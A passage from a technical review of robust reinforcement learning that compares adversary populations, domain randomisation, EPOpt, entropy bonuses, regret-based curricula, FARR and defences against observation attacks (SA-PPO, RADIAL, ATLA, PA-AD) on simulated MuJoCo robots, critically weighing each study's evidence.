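| Ant, tests A, C, F, H | 563 | 1,090 | 850 | 773 | 725 |

The near-tie on Hopper is an average of two lopsided results. Training against three adversaries beat domain randomisation by 36 per cent in five tests and lost by 64 per cent in the other three, where it was barely better than plain PPO. Domain randomisation scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in every test. On these figures, domain randomisation is the better choice for worst-case performance, which is the usual reason for training against adversaries.

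Tests C and E both make Hopper's foot rougher. According to the paper's descriptions, G does too and H doesn't, but the results tables list H before G, so the two labels may be swapped. If so, the rougher foot is causing the adversarially trained agents to fail. Either way, returns within each group are so similar that the eight tests cover little more than two different conditions.

On Ant, domain randomisation had the highest mean in all eight tests. The populations beat the single adversary in the easier group of tests and fell slightly behind it in the harder group. The ranking in the harder group is uncertain because the standard deviations are often at least as large as the differences between regimes.

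The rankings are more consistent on HalfCheetah, where five adversaries had the highest mean in seven tests and three adversaries in the eighth, while domain randomisation came last in all of them. But individual results vary a lot. In test B, five adversaries earned 6,880 ± 1,090 and plain PPO earned 6,020 ± 880. If the ± values describe the spread over the ten seeds, which is unclear from the paper, the gap of 860 is about twice its standard error (the typical error in an estimated gap). On the same assumption, the gap of 1,040 between three adversaries and one in Hopper's test A is nearly four times its standard error. The evidence that training with several adversaries works better than training with one is strongest on Hopper.

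### Swapping adversaries between seeds

In another experiment, Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether agents trained against a single adversary had learned to handle disturbances in general or only those from that adversary. Each seed had produced one agent and one adversary that trained together. The researchers ran every agent against every adversary from the other seeds, with 20 trials per pairing. All the adversaries were the same kind, with the same force limit, so an agent that had solved the worst-case problem should have handled any of them.

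Agents trained against one adversary earned high returns against that adversary but very low returns against adversaries from other seeds, so their training results made them look robust when they weren't. Agents trained against three adversaries did about as well against adversaries from other seeds as against their own.

This is good evidence against the single-adversary agents, because the swapped adversaries that beat them were permitted opponents. It is weaker evidence for the population agents, because they faced only adversaries from other populations, which may be weaker because each shares the simulator steps with two others. The reported score also averages over a seed's three adversaries, which can hide one that does great damage. The researchers acknowledge that weak adversaries could explain the result, but cite the higher returns on the mass and friction tests as evidence of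 real robustness. Testing the population agents against the adversaries from the single-adversary runs would have been a more direct check.

A stronger version of the test trains a new adversary against each finished agent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) does this on four MuJoCo tasks with five seeds. The new adversary can learn to exploit that agent's weaknesses, whereas a swapped adversary succeeds only if it happens to exploit them. Adversaries trained this way have also beaten strong Go programs.

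Overfitting to one opponent also occurs outside simulated robotics. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* reports that earlier attempts at adversarial training in competitive games protected an agent against a specific adversary but left it vulnerable to new ones. It conjectures that the agents had met too little variety in training, and also proposes a population of opponents as the remedy.

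### Domain randomisation with a different friction range

Oddly, domain randomisation came last on HalfCheetah, even on the validation set, where it had trained. Its mean return there was 3,864, against 5,659 for plain PPO. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the agent did much better at low friction than elsewhere and had apparently learned to favour those conditions at the expense of the rest.

The researchers attribute this partly to the average-case objective and partly to difficulties in optimisation. Training with domain randomisation must have optimised even that objective poorly, because the agent's average was low too, and plain PPO had already produced a policy with a much higher average over the same conditions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) describes this as a general drawback of the method: the randomised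 environments can differ so much that it is hard to learn one policy for all of them, which makes training slower and less stable.

The original friction range, from 0.1 to 0.9, made every training floor more slippery than normal. When the researchers changed it to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomisation went from the worst regime on HalfCheetah to the best. The results appear only as charts, and the test conditions seem to have changed with the training range, so the test may have become easier as well as the training. Still, this one choice about the baseline reversed the ranking of the two leading methods on this task. The 75 per cent lead of five adversaries over domain randomisation was measured with the original, badly chosen range.

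The study argues that populations avoid this problem because nobody has to specify a range of masses or frictions. That is a practical advantage when the designers don't know what will vary. But someone still has to limit the adversary's torques, and the researchers kept that limit at 0.25 throughout. A population might be just as sensitive to a bad limit.

Choosing the wrong parameter to randomise can be as harmful as choosing the wrong range. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) tested this in safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must also keep a cost, such as the number of unsafe states it enters, below a limit. Agents trained with domain randomisation on half of the test environments earned 1.14 times the reward of standard safe training on average, but met the safety limit in only 76 per cent of test cases, fewer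 than with adversarial training. When the randomised parameter was different from the one that varied in the test, domain randomisation improved little on standard training. A comparison with domain randomisation should therefore report what the researchers randomised, over what range, and how they chose both.

### The disagreement with RARL and a later comparison

In the 2020 study by Vinitsky and colleagues, training with a single adversary did slightly worse than plain PPO on the validation sets for Hopper and HalfCheetah, although it did better on the held-out tests for all three tasks. The validation results conflict with the finding of Pinto and colleagues that a single adversary improves returns under altered mass and friction. Pinto helped Vinitsky and colleagues understand and reproduce RARL, so a simple misunderstanding of the method is unlikely.

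They suspect that the type of adversary explains the difference. RARL's adversary pushes on hand-picked body parts, and a push on the foot may resemble a change in friction more closely than an added torque does. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different base algorithms, and RARL trained its two players in alternation instead of updating them together. Neither study changed only the type of adversary, so the cause is still unclear.

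The nearest thing to a replication is the work of Dong and colleagues. They compared no adversary, one adversary and a population of ten on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with forces on body parts as in RARL. They then froze each agent and trained new adversaries against it, using ten seeds. The table gives the normalised return under attack:

| Base algorithm and task | One adversary | Ten adversaries |
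|---|---|---|
| TRPO, Hopper | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.007 |
| TRPO, HalfCheetah | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 |
| TRPO, Walker2d | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |
| PPO, Hopper | 0.88 ± 0.009 | 0.68 ± 0.17 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.39 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.51 ± 0.16 | 0.53 ± 0.24 |

The population's advantage on Hopper reappears with TRPO but reverses with PPO, which the 2020 study used. On the other two tasks, the differences are small compared with the reported variation. With TRPO, the population also did badly on Walker2d without any disturbance, with a return of 0.43 compared with 0.84 for one adversary. These results make it hard to generalize the 2020 finding about populations.

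However, Dong and colleagues used the population as a baseline for their own new method, which trains the agent only against the three most harmful of ten adversaries. With TRPO, their method scored 0.84 on Hopper, 0.52 on HalfCheetah and 0.68 on Walker2d. They list one set of settings and report no separate tuning for the population method. Their batches contained 4,000 simulator steps, compared with 100,000 in the 2020 study. If ten adversaries shared each batch, as they do in the original algorithm, each had about 400 steps to learn from, less than half of a full-length episode. The population may have done badly because its adversaries were undertrained, a risk that the 2020 study had raised about large populations.

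The same comparison gives some support to RARL. When the adversary applied forces to body parts, training against a single adversary raised the return under attack on Hopper from 0.42 to 0.54 with TRPO and from 0.65 to 0.88 with PPO. On Walker2d, it helped with PPO but not with TRPO. These attacks used the same kind of force as the training, so the results don't settle the dispute about mass and friction.

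Dong and colleagues left out domain randomisation, so their experiments can't test the most surprising part of the 2020 results. Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark can't test it either, because its library includes RARL and domain randomisation but no adversary population. To settle the question, researchers would have to train one adversary and several with both kinds of disturbance, on the same base algorithm, and compare them with domain randomisation, tuning its ranges as carefully as everything else.

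## When ordinary or randomised training matches specialised methods

Domain randomisation was competitive with adversary populations, provided its friction range was well chosen. In other comparisons, ordinary algorithms trained on varied physics have matched methods designed to cope with such variation, and uniform sampling has matched methods that select training environments. But simple training methods can do badly, particularly when the simulator can produce environments that no agent could handle.

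### Training on the worst simulators

EPOpt (ensemble policy optimisation), introduced in 2017, extends domain randomisation by updating the policy only on the episodes with the lowest returns in each batch. It therefore optimises conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of the average return. RL², introduced in 2016, instead gives the agent a network with memory that also receives its past actions and rewards, so the agent can infer the physics of its environment and adapt.

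In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested both methods with two base algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic, which updates the policy after every few steps). The tasks were HalfCheetah, Hopper and four simpler control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had a version with normal physics, a random version with parameters drawn from a range around the normal values, and an extreme version with every parameter drawn from outside that range. On HalfCheetah, for example, normal joint friction is 0.8, the random range is 0.5 to 1.1, and the extreme values lie between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4.

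The researchers measured how often an agent reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres, rather than its reward, because a heavier body can change the reward without changing what counts as success. The interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: normal training with random tests, normal training with extreme tests, and random training with extreme tests. Every agent trained for 15,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the whole search for settings five times.

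| Success rate in per cent, average of six tasks | Normal physics | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| EPOpt on A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| RL² on A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt on PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² on PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

The RL² rows use a network with memory, while the other rows use a simple network without it. In the interpolation column, the plain A2C and PPO agents trained on randomly drawn physics settings, so they serve as domain randomisation baselines.

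Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms generalise better than the specialised methods. Their results support this for RL² and for EPOpt on A2C, which barely learned the tasks even with normal physics. But EPOpt on PPO beat plain PPO in all three columns and had the highest interpolation score of any method, while plain A2C had the highest extrapolation score.

EPOpt's lead over PPO comes mostly from two tasks, Pendulum and Hopper. On Pendulum, where the agent must hold a pendulum upright, PPO trained with normal physics never succeeded and scored zero in extrapolation. Without that task, EPOpt's lead in extrapolation falls from 11 points to 2. In interpolation, the lead falls from 15 points to 8 without Pendulum, and to almost nothing without Hopper as well.

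On Pendulum with normal physics, EPOpt on PPO succeeded every time. This may be due to batch size, because EPOpt collected 100 whole episodes before each update, whereas the search for PPO's settings tried trajectories of only 128 to 512 steps. Selecting difficult simulators can't explain the result, because every episode used the same simulator. Training PPO on equally large batches without discarding any episodes would have tested whether batch size was the cause.

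The poor results for RL² also have more than one possible cause. PPO with a memory network succeeded in only 27 per cent of episodes with normal physics, so the network accounts for much of the failure of RL² with PPO. The network doesn't explain the failure with A2C, which succeeded in 81 per cent of episodes with a memory network but 46 per cent with RL².

### An entropy bonus as a robust baseline

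EPOpt needs a range of simulators to train on. An agent may also become more robust in a single simulator if its training rewards it for acting unpredictably. SAC and related algorithms do this by maximising

$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; P, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) + \beta \, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

where $P$ is the transition rule, $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions.

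In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) use the example of a robot pushing a puck to a goal to illustrate why an entropy bonus might help. The policy from standard training always took the same route, while the policy trained with the bonus took many. When the researchers placed an obstacle on the table, the standard policy almost always hit it, but the other policy often got round it.

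They also prove a result about worst-case performance. With $\beta = 1$, positive rewards and episodes of $T$ steps,

$$\min_{\tilde{P} \in \mathcal{P}(\pi)} J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; \tilde{P}, r) \;\ge\; T \exp\!\big( J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; P, \bar{r}) \big)$$

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{T} \log r + \mathcal{H}(s' \mid s, a)$$

The left side is the worst result, including the entropy bonus, that an adversary can cause by replacing $P$ with a similar transition rule $\tilde{P}$. The right side depends only on the original simulator, so ordinary training can maximise it and thereby raise a lower bound on the worst case. The altered reward $\bar{r}$ is more pessimistic than $r$. Apart from the entropy terms, the bound is roughly $T$ times the geometric mean of the rewards, which a single very small reward can sharply lower.

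The proof has three steps:

1. It rewrites the return under $\tilde{P}$ as an average over episodes from the original simulator, weighted by how much likelier each is under $\tilde{P}$ than under $P$. Taking logarithms turns these weights into terms added to the reward. Changing the physics is now equivalent to changing the reward.
2. It replaces the limit on the adversary's changes with a penalty for making them.
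3. It solves for the adversary's best choice. The remaining term is the entropy of the agent's actions plus the entropy of the next state.

The link with entropy is clearest when the adversary changes rewards directly. Its best strategy is to make an action less rewarding the more often the agent uses it. If the agent chooses one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the adversary lowers the common action's reward by about 2.2 points relative to the rare one's. An agent that varies its actions is harder to exploit in this way.

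The size of the set $\mathcal{P}(\pi)$ grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger bonus should protect against larger changes. But the guarantee applies to the original reward $r$ only if the agent trains on $\bar{r}$, which may require knowing how random the environment is in each state. The theorem also assumes that the next state has finite entropy, which excludes standard MuJoCo tasks because the current state and action fully determine the next state.

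An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that for any set of possible reward functions, entropy-regularised training on some single reward function produces the best worst-case policy. This result has a similar practical limit, because the proof uses the logarithm of that policy's own action probabilities as the reward. A researcher would have to solve the robust problem before knowing what reward to use.

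Eysenbach and Levine's main comparison was between entropy-regularised training and two purpose-built methods from 2019, PR-MDP and NR-MDP. In PR-MDP, an adversary occasionally picks the action instead of the agent, while in NR-MDP it mixes a small share of its own action into the agent's. Both build on DDPG, which the comparison also included as a baseline. The tests changed the robots' masses. Entropy-regularised training used five seeds and 30 test episodes per policy. In the charted results, it was at least competitive with the purpose-built methods when the entropy bonus had a large weight.

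This is good evidence that an entropy-regularised algorithm belongs among the baselines, but weaker evidence that the bonus itself beats an adversary, because the methods differ in other ways too. The researchers also trained with a small weight on the bonus, which is a better control for its effect. In another experiment, they moved the puck partway through an episode. All the weights worked when the puck wasn't moved, but only the largest worked when it was moved further.

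Another test added noise to a standard policy to see whether this would match entropy-regularised training. In a navigation task with a new obstacle, the noisy policy could get round the obstacle but strayed into areas with a large penalty. The entropy-regularised policy acted predictably near those areas and more randomly elsewhere, so its benefit in this task didn't come from noise alone.

A further test, closer to the worst case, compared entropy-regularised training with standard training on a robot inserting a peg into a hole. For each policy, a search algorithm found the most harmful shift of the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the entropy-regularised policy still worked, and neither could handle larger shifts. The test didn't include PR-MDP or NR-MDP, so it doesn't show whether either would have done better.

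### Choosing training levels by regret

Domain randomisation draws training environments without considering what the agent still has to learn. A curriculum method tries to choose more useful ones. In this research, a level is one complete configuration of an environment, such as a particular maze. Many recent methods look for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own:

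$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) - U(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $U$ is the expected return, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level. Suppose reaching the goal scores one point. If the agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time in a maze that the best policy always solves, its regret is 0.8. In a maze with no route to the goal, both score zero, so the regret is zero. An adversary that minimises the agent's return therefore has an incentive to choose the impossible maze, but one that maximises regret does not.

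Nobody knows the best possible return on a complicated level, so practical methods estimate how far the agent falls short of it. One estimate, MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has earned on the level and subtracts the critic's prediction of its return. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than the critic predicted. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, stores those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels.

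*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested regret-based methods on JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots with laser range sensors must reach a goal without hitting anything. With four robots, none of these methods outperformed domain randomisation, which sampled levels uniformly.

To find out why, the researchers took the best PLR agent from the single-robot version and collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rate $p$ spread evenly from 0 to 1. They compared each regret estimate with $p$ and with $p(1-p)$, which they call learnability. Learnability is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was still high for many levels that the agent had already mastered.

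The levels that the methods stored during training confirm the problem:

| Levels (average during training) | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The last two rows come from agents trained with the researchers' own method, so they aren't exactly comparable with the other rows. But the stored levels offered about as little to learn from as random ones, which would explain why selecting them brought no advantage. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the critic is the cause. A JaxNav robot sees only part of its surroundings, which makes its future return hard to predict, and both estimates depend on that prediction.

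Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), runs the current policy on thousands of random levels, measures how often it succeeds and trains on the levels with the highest $p(1-p)$. They also replaced the usual handful of hand-designed test levels with a worst-case evaluation:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones in the set.
2. Run each agent ten times on every level.
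3. Select the fraction $\alpha$ of levels on which that agent did worst.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its success rate, the CVaR at level $\alpha$.

The second run prevents bad luck from being mistaken for weakness. An agent that succeeds half the time on every level would, by chance, fail all ten attempts on about ten of the 10,000 levels. It would then score zero on its worst 0.1 per cent of levels in the first run, but about 50 per cent on the same levels in the second. Each agent is tested on its own worst levels, much as a fair attack test trains a new adversary against each agent.

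On single-robot JaxNav, with ten seeds, all the methods, including uniform sampling, had similar average success over the whole set of levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels. On Minigrid, a maze task, most methods were about equal on the hand-designed levels, but SFL again did better on the worst levels.

However, SFL had the advantage of using more simulator steps than ACCEL in the same computing time. With the single-robot settings, SFL runs 10 million steps to choose levels for every 6.6 million steps of training. The simulator is so fast that the extra steps take little time. On a slow simulator, domain randomisation might make better use of the same time. SFL also applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the environment.

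Regret may still be a good objective, even though the regret-based methods failed. For single-robot JaxNav, the researchers built an oracle that drew only solvable levels and selected those with the highest failure rate, which is close to true regret. It was the only method to match SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. Without the restriction to solvable levels, selecting by failure rate did badly because it filled training with levels that no agent could solve.

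### Impossible environments

Impossible levels are a problem for any method that trains on an agent's worst cases. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Lava World, a five-by-five grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal on any square except the agent's starting position. The agent loses one point per step until it finds the goal, for at most 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there.

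If the goal is in the lava, an agent that searches the platform for the whole episode loses 20 points, while one that jumps straight in loses about 15. An adversary that minimises the agent's return therefore always puts the goal in the lava, and the agent learns to jump immediately. This is optimal for the worst-case objective but useless if real goals are always on the platform. A designer could forbid lava goals by hand in this small example, but finding every impossible combination in a realistic simulator may be impractical.

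Domain randomisation also led the agent to jump into the lava, because most squares are lava and jumping gives the best average score. Maximising regret did better but didn't remove the problem, because an impossible goal can have positive regret. When the goal is in the lava, an agent that searches the platform for it scores five points lower than one that jumps.

The researchers' method, FARR, defines a setting $\theta$ as feasible if some policy can earn an average return of at least $\lambda$. In Lava World, $\lambda$ is −10, which rules out every goal in the lava. FARR then changes the payoff of the game between agent and adversary:

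$$U^\lambda(\pi, \theta) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', \theta) < \lambda \\ U(\pi, \theta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The adversary tries to minimise this payoff. If the constant $C$ is larger than any return the agent could earn, an infeasible setting is always a bad choice for the adversary. Lanier and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the ordinary worst-case game restricted to feasible settings. FARR tests whether a setting is feasible by training a separate policy on it and checking the return.

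The FARR paper compared FARR with minimax (the plain worst-case objective), regret and domain randomisation. FARR, minimax and regret all use an adversary, and the paper applied the same solver to each. The solver builds up a collection of policies and settings and repeatedly computes the best mixture for each player. With different solvers, a difference in results could have come from the solver rather than the objective. For domain randomisation, the paper trained a single policy until it stopped improving.

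Besides Lava World, the tests used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with random horizontal forces on the torso. The adversary chose the shape of the distribution of these forces, and some settings made progress almost impossible. To find the feasible settings for the final test, the researchers divided the adversary's options into a grid of 121 settings and trained seven policies on each. They then measured each method's worst average return over the feasible settings, for three values of $\lambda$ per task.

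FARR performed well throughout, while minimax consistently failed. Domain randomisation and regret also did well on Hopper at the highest threshold, $\lambda = 600$, and regret did well on HalfCheetah at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. Higher thresholds exclude more of the difficult settings. When a test includes only milder forces, FARR's added complexity may bring little benefit.

The poor results for regret outside JaxNav have a different explanation, which is that low regret and a high worst-case return are different goals. In these other tests, the researchers estimated the best return by training a policy for each setting, so the estimate didn't depend on the agent's critic. Suppose the best possible return is 1,000 in a light wind and 300 in a strong one. A policy that earns 900 and 200 has a regret of 100 in both. One that earns 600 and 280 has a regret of 400 in the light wind, but its worst-case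 return is higher, at 280 instead of 200.

The evidence for FARR is strong if its users know what return to expect in deployment. The test measured the worst return above a threshold $\lambda$, and only FARR received $\lambda$ during training. An additional baseline, domain randomisation restricted to feasible settings, would have shown how much of FARR's advantage comes from excluding impossible settings and how much from concentrating on the hardest feasible ones.

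### Did the tests or the tuning favour the simple method?

A simple baseline may beat a specialised method because the test averages over environments much like those used in training. Similarity to the training levels can't fully explain why domain randomisation did so well in Rutherford and colleagues' four-robot tests, however, because these included hand-designed maps with up to ten robots. Easy tests also hide differences between methods. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid from 60 to 30, all the methods performed about equally.

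The extrapolation score used by Packer and colleagues is also a poor test of EPOpt. Two of its three parts come from agents trained with normal physics, where EPOpt has no range of simulators to choose from. The extreme conditions were also not always harder. On MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, A2C scored 84 per cent in interpolation and 90 per cent in extrapolation. The researchers think many of the extreme settings gave the car a stronger push, which made the hill easier to climb.

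The same objection applies less strongly to the results of Eysenbach and Levine. They tested with changed masses, while PR-MDP and NR-MDP train against disturbed actions, but they took their tasks from the paper that introduced those two methods, where the tasks were chosen to demonstrate robustness.

Poor tuning is a more convincing explanation for EPOpt's failure on A2C. Packer and colleagues searched over learning rates and some other settings, but fixed EPOpt's batch size at 100 episodes and its selected fraction at 10 per cent. With 15,000 training episodes, this allowed only 150 batches. The first 100 used every episode, so EPOpt focused on the worst cases only in the last 50. Plain A2C updates every 5 to 15 steps, so it gets far more updates from the same number of episodes. A smaller batch might have made EPOpt work on A2C, so its near-zero scores are weak evidence against training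 on worst cases.

Tuning could have affected the JaxNav results too. Rutherford and colleagues chose PPO's settings to make domain randomisation perform well, then reused them for every other method. They tuned the settings specific to each curriculum method separately, with 90 runs for PLR and 270 for ACCEL, compared with 60 for SFL. But they tuned everything on the single-robot version and reused the settings for four robots.

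Two further results suggest that the regret estimates were the main problem on the single-robot version. The oracle did well with PPO settings chosen for domain randomisation, and PLR and ACCEL improved when learnability replaced MaxMC. The researchers didn't run the oracle with four robots, where true regret is hard to measure, so poor tuning could still have contributed to the failure there.

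## Observation attacks from 2020 to 2022: how new attacks lowered earlier scores

A better attack can change how robust a method appears, even when the baselines stay the same. This happened several times to a family of defences against observation attacks, which falsify the agent's sensor readings. On Hopper, the earliest of these defences kept 93 per cent of its normal return under one attack from 2020, but only 23 per cent under a later attack with the same perturbation budget. It still did better than undefended PPO under both attacks.

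### SA-PPO and the Robust Sarsa attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced SA-PPO, or state-adversarial PPO. (This is not the team of Zhang, Hu and Başar, who analysed RARL's stability.) SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO's loss, often called SA-Reg. A neural network computes the mean $\mu(s)$ of the normal distribution from which PPO draws its torques, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The penalty is

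$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s} \; \max_{\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

For each state $s$ that the agent visits, the maximum is reached at the false observation $\hat{s}$ within the budget $\epsilon$ that shifts the average torques most. Dividing by $\Sigma$ makes a shift count for less when the agent's actions already vary a lot.

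This maximum is hard to compute because the gradient is zero at $\hat{s} = s$, so an ordinary gradient search that starts there can't move. Adding random noise lets the search move, but it may still miss the largest value. Convex relaxation instead replaces the network's non-linear parts with simpler constraints and gives a value at least as high as the true maximum. The scores below come from the convex version.

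Training PPO on attacked observations performed badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the agent's observations in half of its training steps, the resulting Hopper agent scored only 174 even when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 for plain PPO.

They also found that the existing attack on PPO was weak. It used PPO's critic to find an observation $\hat{s}$ with a low value $V(\hat{s})$. But $V(\hat{s})$ is the value of actually being in $\hat{s}$, and the robot is still in $s$, so an observation that resembles a fall doesn't necessarily lead to a bad action.

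They designed two replacements. The maximal action difference attack, or MAD, picks the observation that changes the agent's action most at each step. This is the same quantity that SA-PPO's penalty reduces, so SA-PPO should do well against it. Robust Sarsa instead estimates which actions are harmful:

1. The attacker runs the frozen agent and records its states, actions and rewards.
2. It trains a new network $Q(s, a)$ to predict the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It uses the Sarsa rule, which moves $Q(s, a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the agent's next action.
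3. A penalty during this training discourages $Q$ from changing sharply when the action changes slightly.
4. At each step of the test, the attacker follows the gradient to an observation $\hat{s}$ within the budget that lowers $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$, the predicted return of the action that $\hat{s}$ provokes in the true state.
5. The attacker repeats the process with other penalty weights and reports the lowest return.

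The penalty in step 3 matters because an erratic $Q$ gives the search misleading directions. On Hopper, adding the penalty lowered SA-PPO's return under attack from 3,015 to 1,236. On a humanoid robot, however, the attack did more damage to plain PPO without the penalty.

### RADIAL and a test with only one attack

SA-PPO penalises any change in the agent's action, whether or not it does harm. RADIAL, from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, concentrates on harmful changes. Its loss combines the ordinary loss with a pessimistic one:

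$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RADIAL}} = \kappa \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}} + (1 - \kappa) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

RADIAL computes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ by passing the upper and lower limits of each observed number through the network, layer by layer. The resulting range contains every output that an attacker within the budget could cause, and usually some that no such attacker could. PPO's loss depends on the probability of each action the agent took and on whether it turned out better or worse than expected. RADIAL uses the lowest possible probability for good actions and the highest for bad ones. Training therefore makes good actions likely and bad ones unlikely under any permitted observation.

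Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL beat SA-PPO on Walker2d and Hopper. On Hopper with $\epsilon = 0.075$, RADIAL scored 3,252 and SA-PPO scored 3,165, a difference smaller than either score's standard error. More importantly, they attacked the MuJoCo agents only with MAD. In the 2020 paper, SA-PPO's return was 3,443 under MAD but 1,236 under Robust Sarsa, so a good result against MAD alone is weak evidence of how either defence performs in the worst case.

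### SA-RL and ATLA

MAD and Robust Sarsa choose each false observation separately. A stronger attacker can plan, for example by accepting a good step now if it brings the robot closer to a fall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built such an attack, which later papers call SA-RL. It relies on the fact that, once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and the simulator together form an ordinary Markov decision process for the attacker. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the attacker:

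1. The attacker observes the true state and chooses a shift for every number in the observation. Hopper has 11.
2. The program limits each shift to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. The agent acts on the shifted observation, and the simulator computes the next true state.
4. The attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward.
5. PPO updates the attacker, and the loop repeats.

In theory, the best policy in this decision process is the most harmful attack possible, but PPO may not find it. The researchers therefore trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each agent and reported the lowest return. SA-RL doesn't need access to the agent's network. On Ant, Robust Sarsa reduced plain PPO's return to 268, while SA-RL reduced it to −872 by making the robot move backwards.

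ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) uses the same kind of attacker during training. Like RARL, it alternates between updating the agent and updating the adversary, but its adversary changes observations instead of applying forces.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the agent needs memory. In a small grid world, their adversary could report that the agent was on a neighbouring square, and it repeatedly drove the agent into traps. The agent's policy was a simple table that was optimal without attacks, so the vulnerability doesn't come only from irregularities in neural networks. A policy that used past observations avoided almost all the damage. Some versions of ATLA therefore use an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries information from one step to the next.

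The 2021 paper partly separates the effects of the adversary, the memory and the SA-PPO penalty. The table gives each agent's return under the most harmful of six attacks, including SA-RL:

| What the agent adds to PPO | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 636 | 1,086 | −872 |
| Penalty (SA-PPO) | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 |
| Adversary | 976 | 2,213 | 33 |
| Memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 |
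| Adversary and memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 |
| Adversary, memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 |

The full combination came first on all three tasks. On Ant, most of the gain depended on the penalty, but on Walker2d, adding the penalty to the other two components made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their own figures SA-PPO scores higher on both.

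Two of the eight possible combinations are missing. One is an agent with memory and the penalty but no adversary, so the results can't show whether the full version needs its adversary. ATLA also trained for longer on Hopper and Walker2d, with 5 million steps compared with 2 million for PPO and SA-PPO. The researchers say longer training doesn't help plain PPO under strong attacks, but don't say the same of SA-PPO.

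### PA-AD, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL

SA-RL becomes difficult to train when observations are large, because the attacker must choose a shift for every number. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divide this work between two components. A learned "director" decides what the agent should do wrong, and an "actor", which doesn't learn, searches for an observation that causes it. The attack is called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). On a continuous task such as Hopper, it works as follows:

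1. The director observes the true state and chooses a target action. On Hopper this is three torques, one for each hinge.
2. The actor uses the agent's network to search within the budget for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to the target.
3. The agent acts on that observation, and the simulator computes the next state.
4. The director receives the negative of the agent's reward and learns from it.

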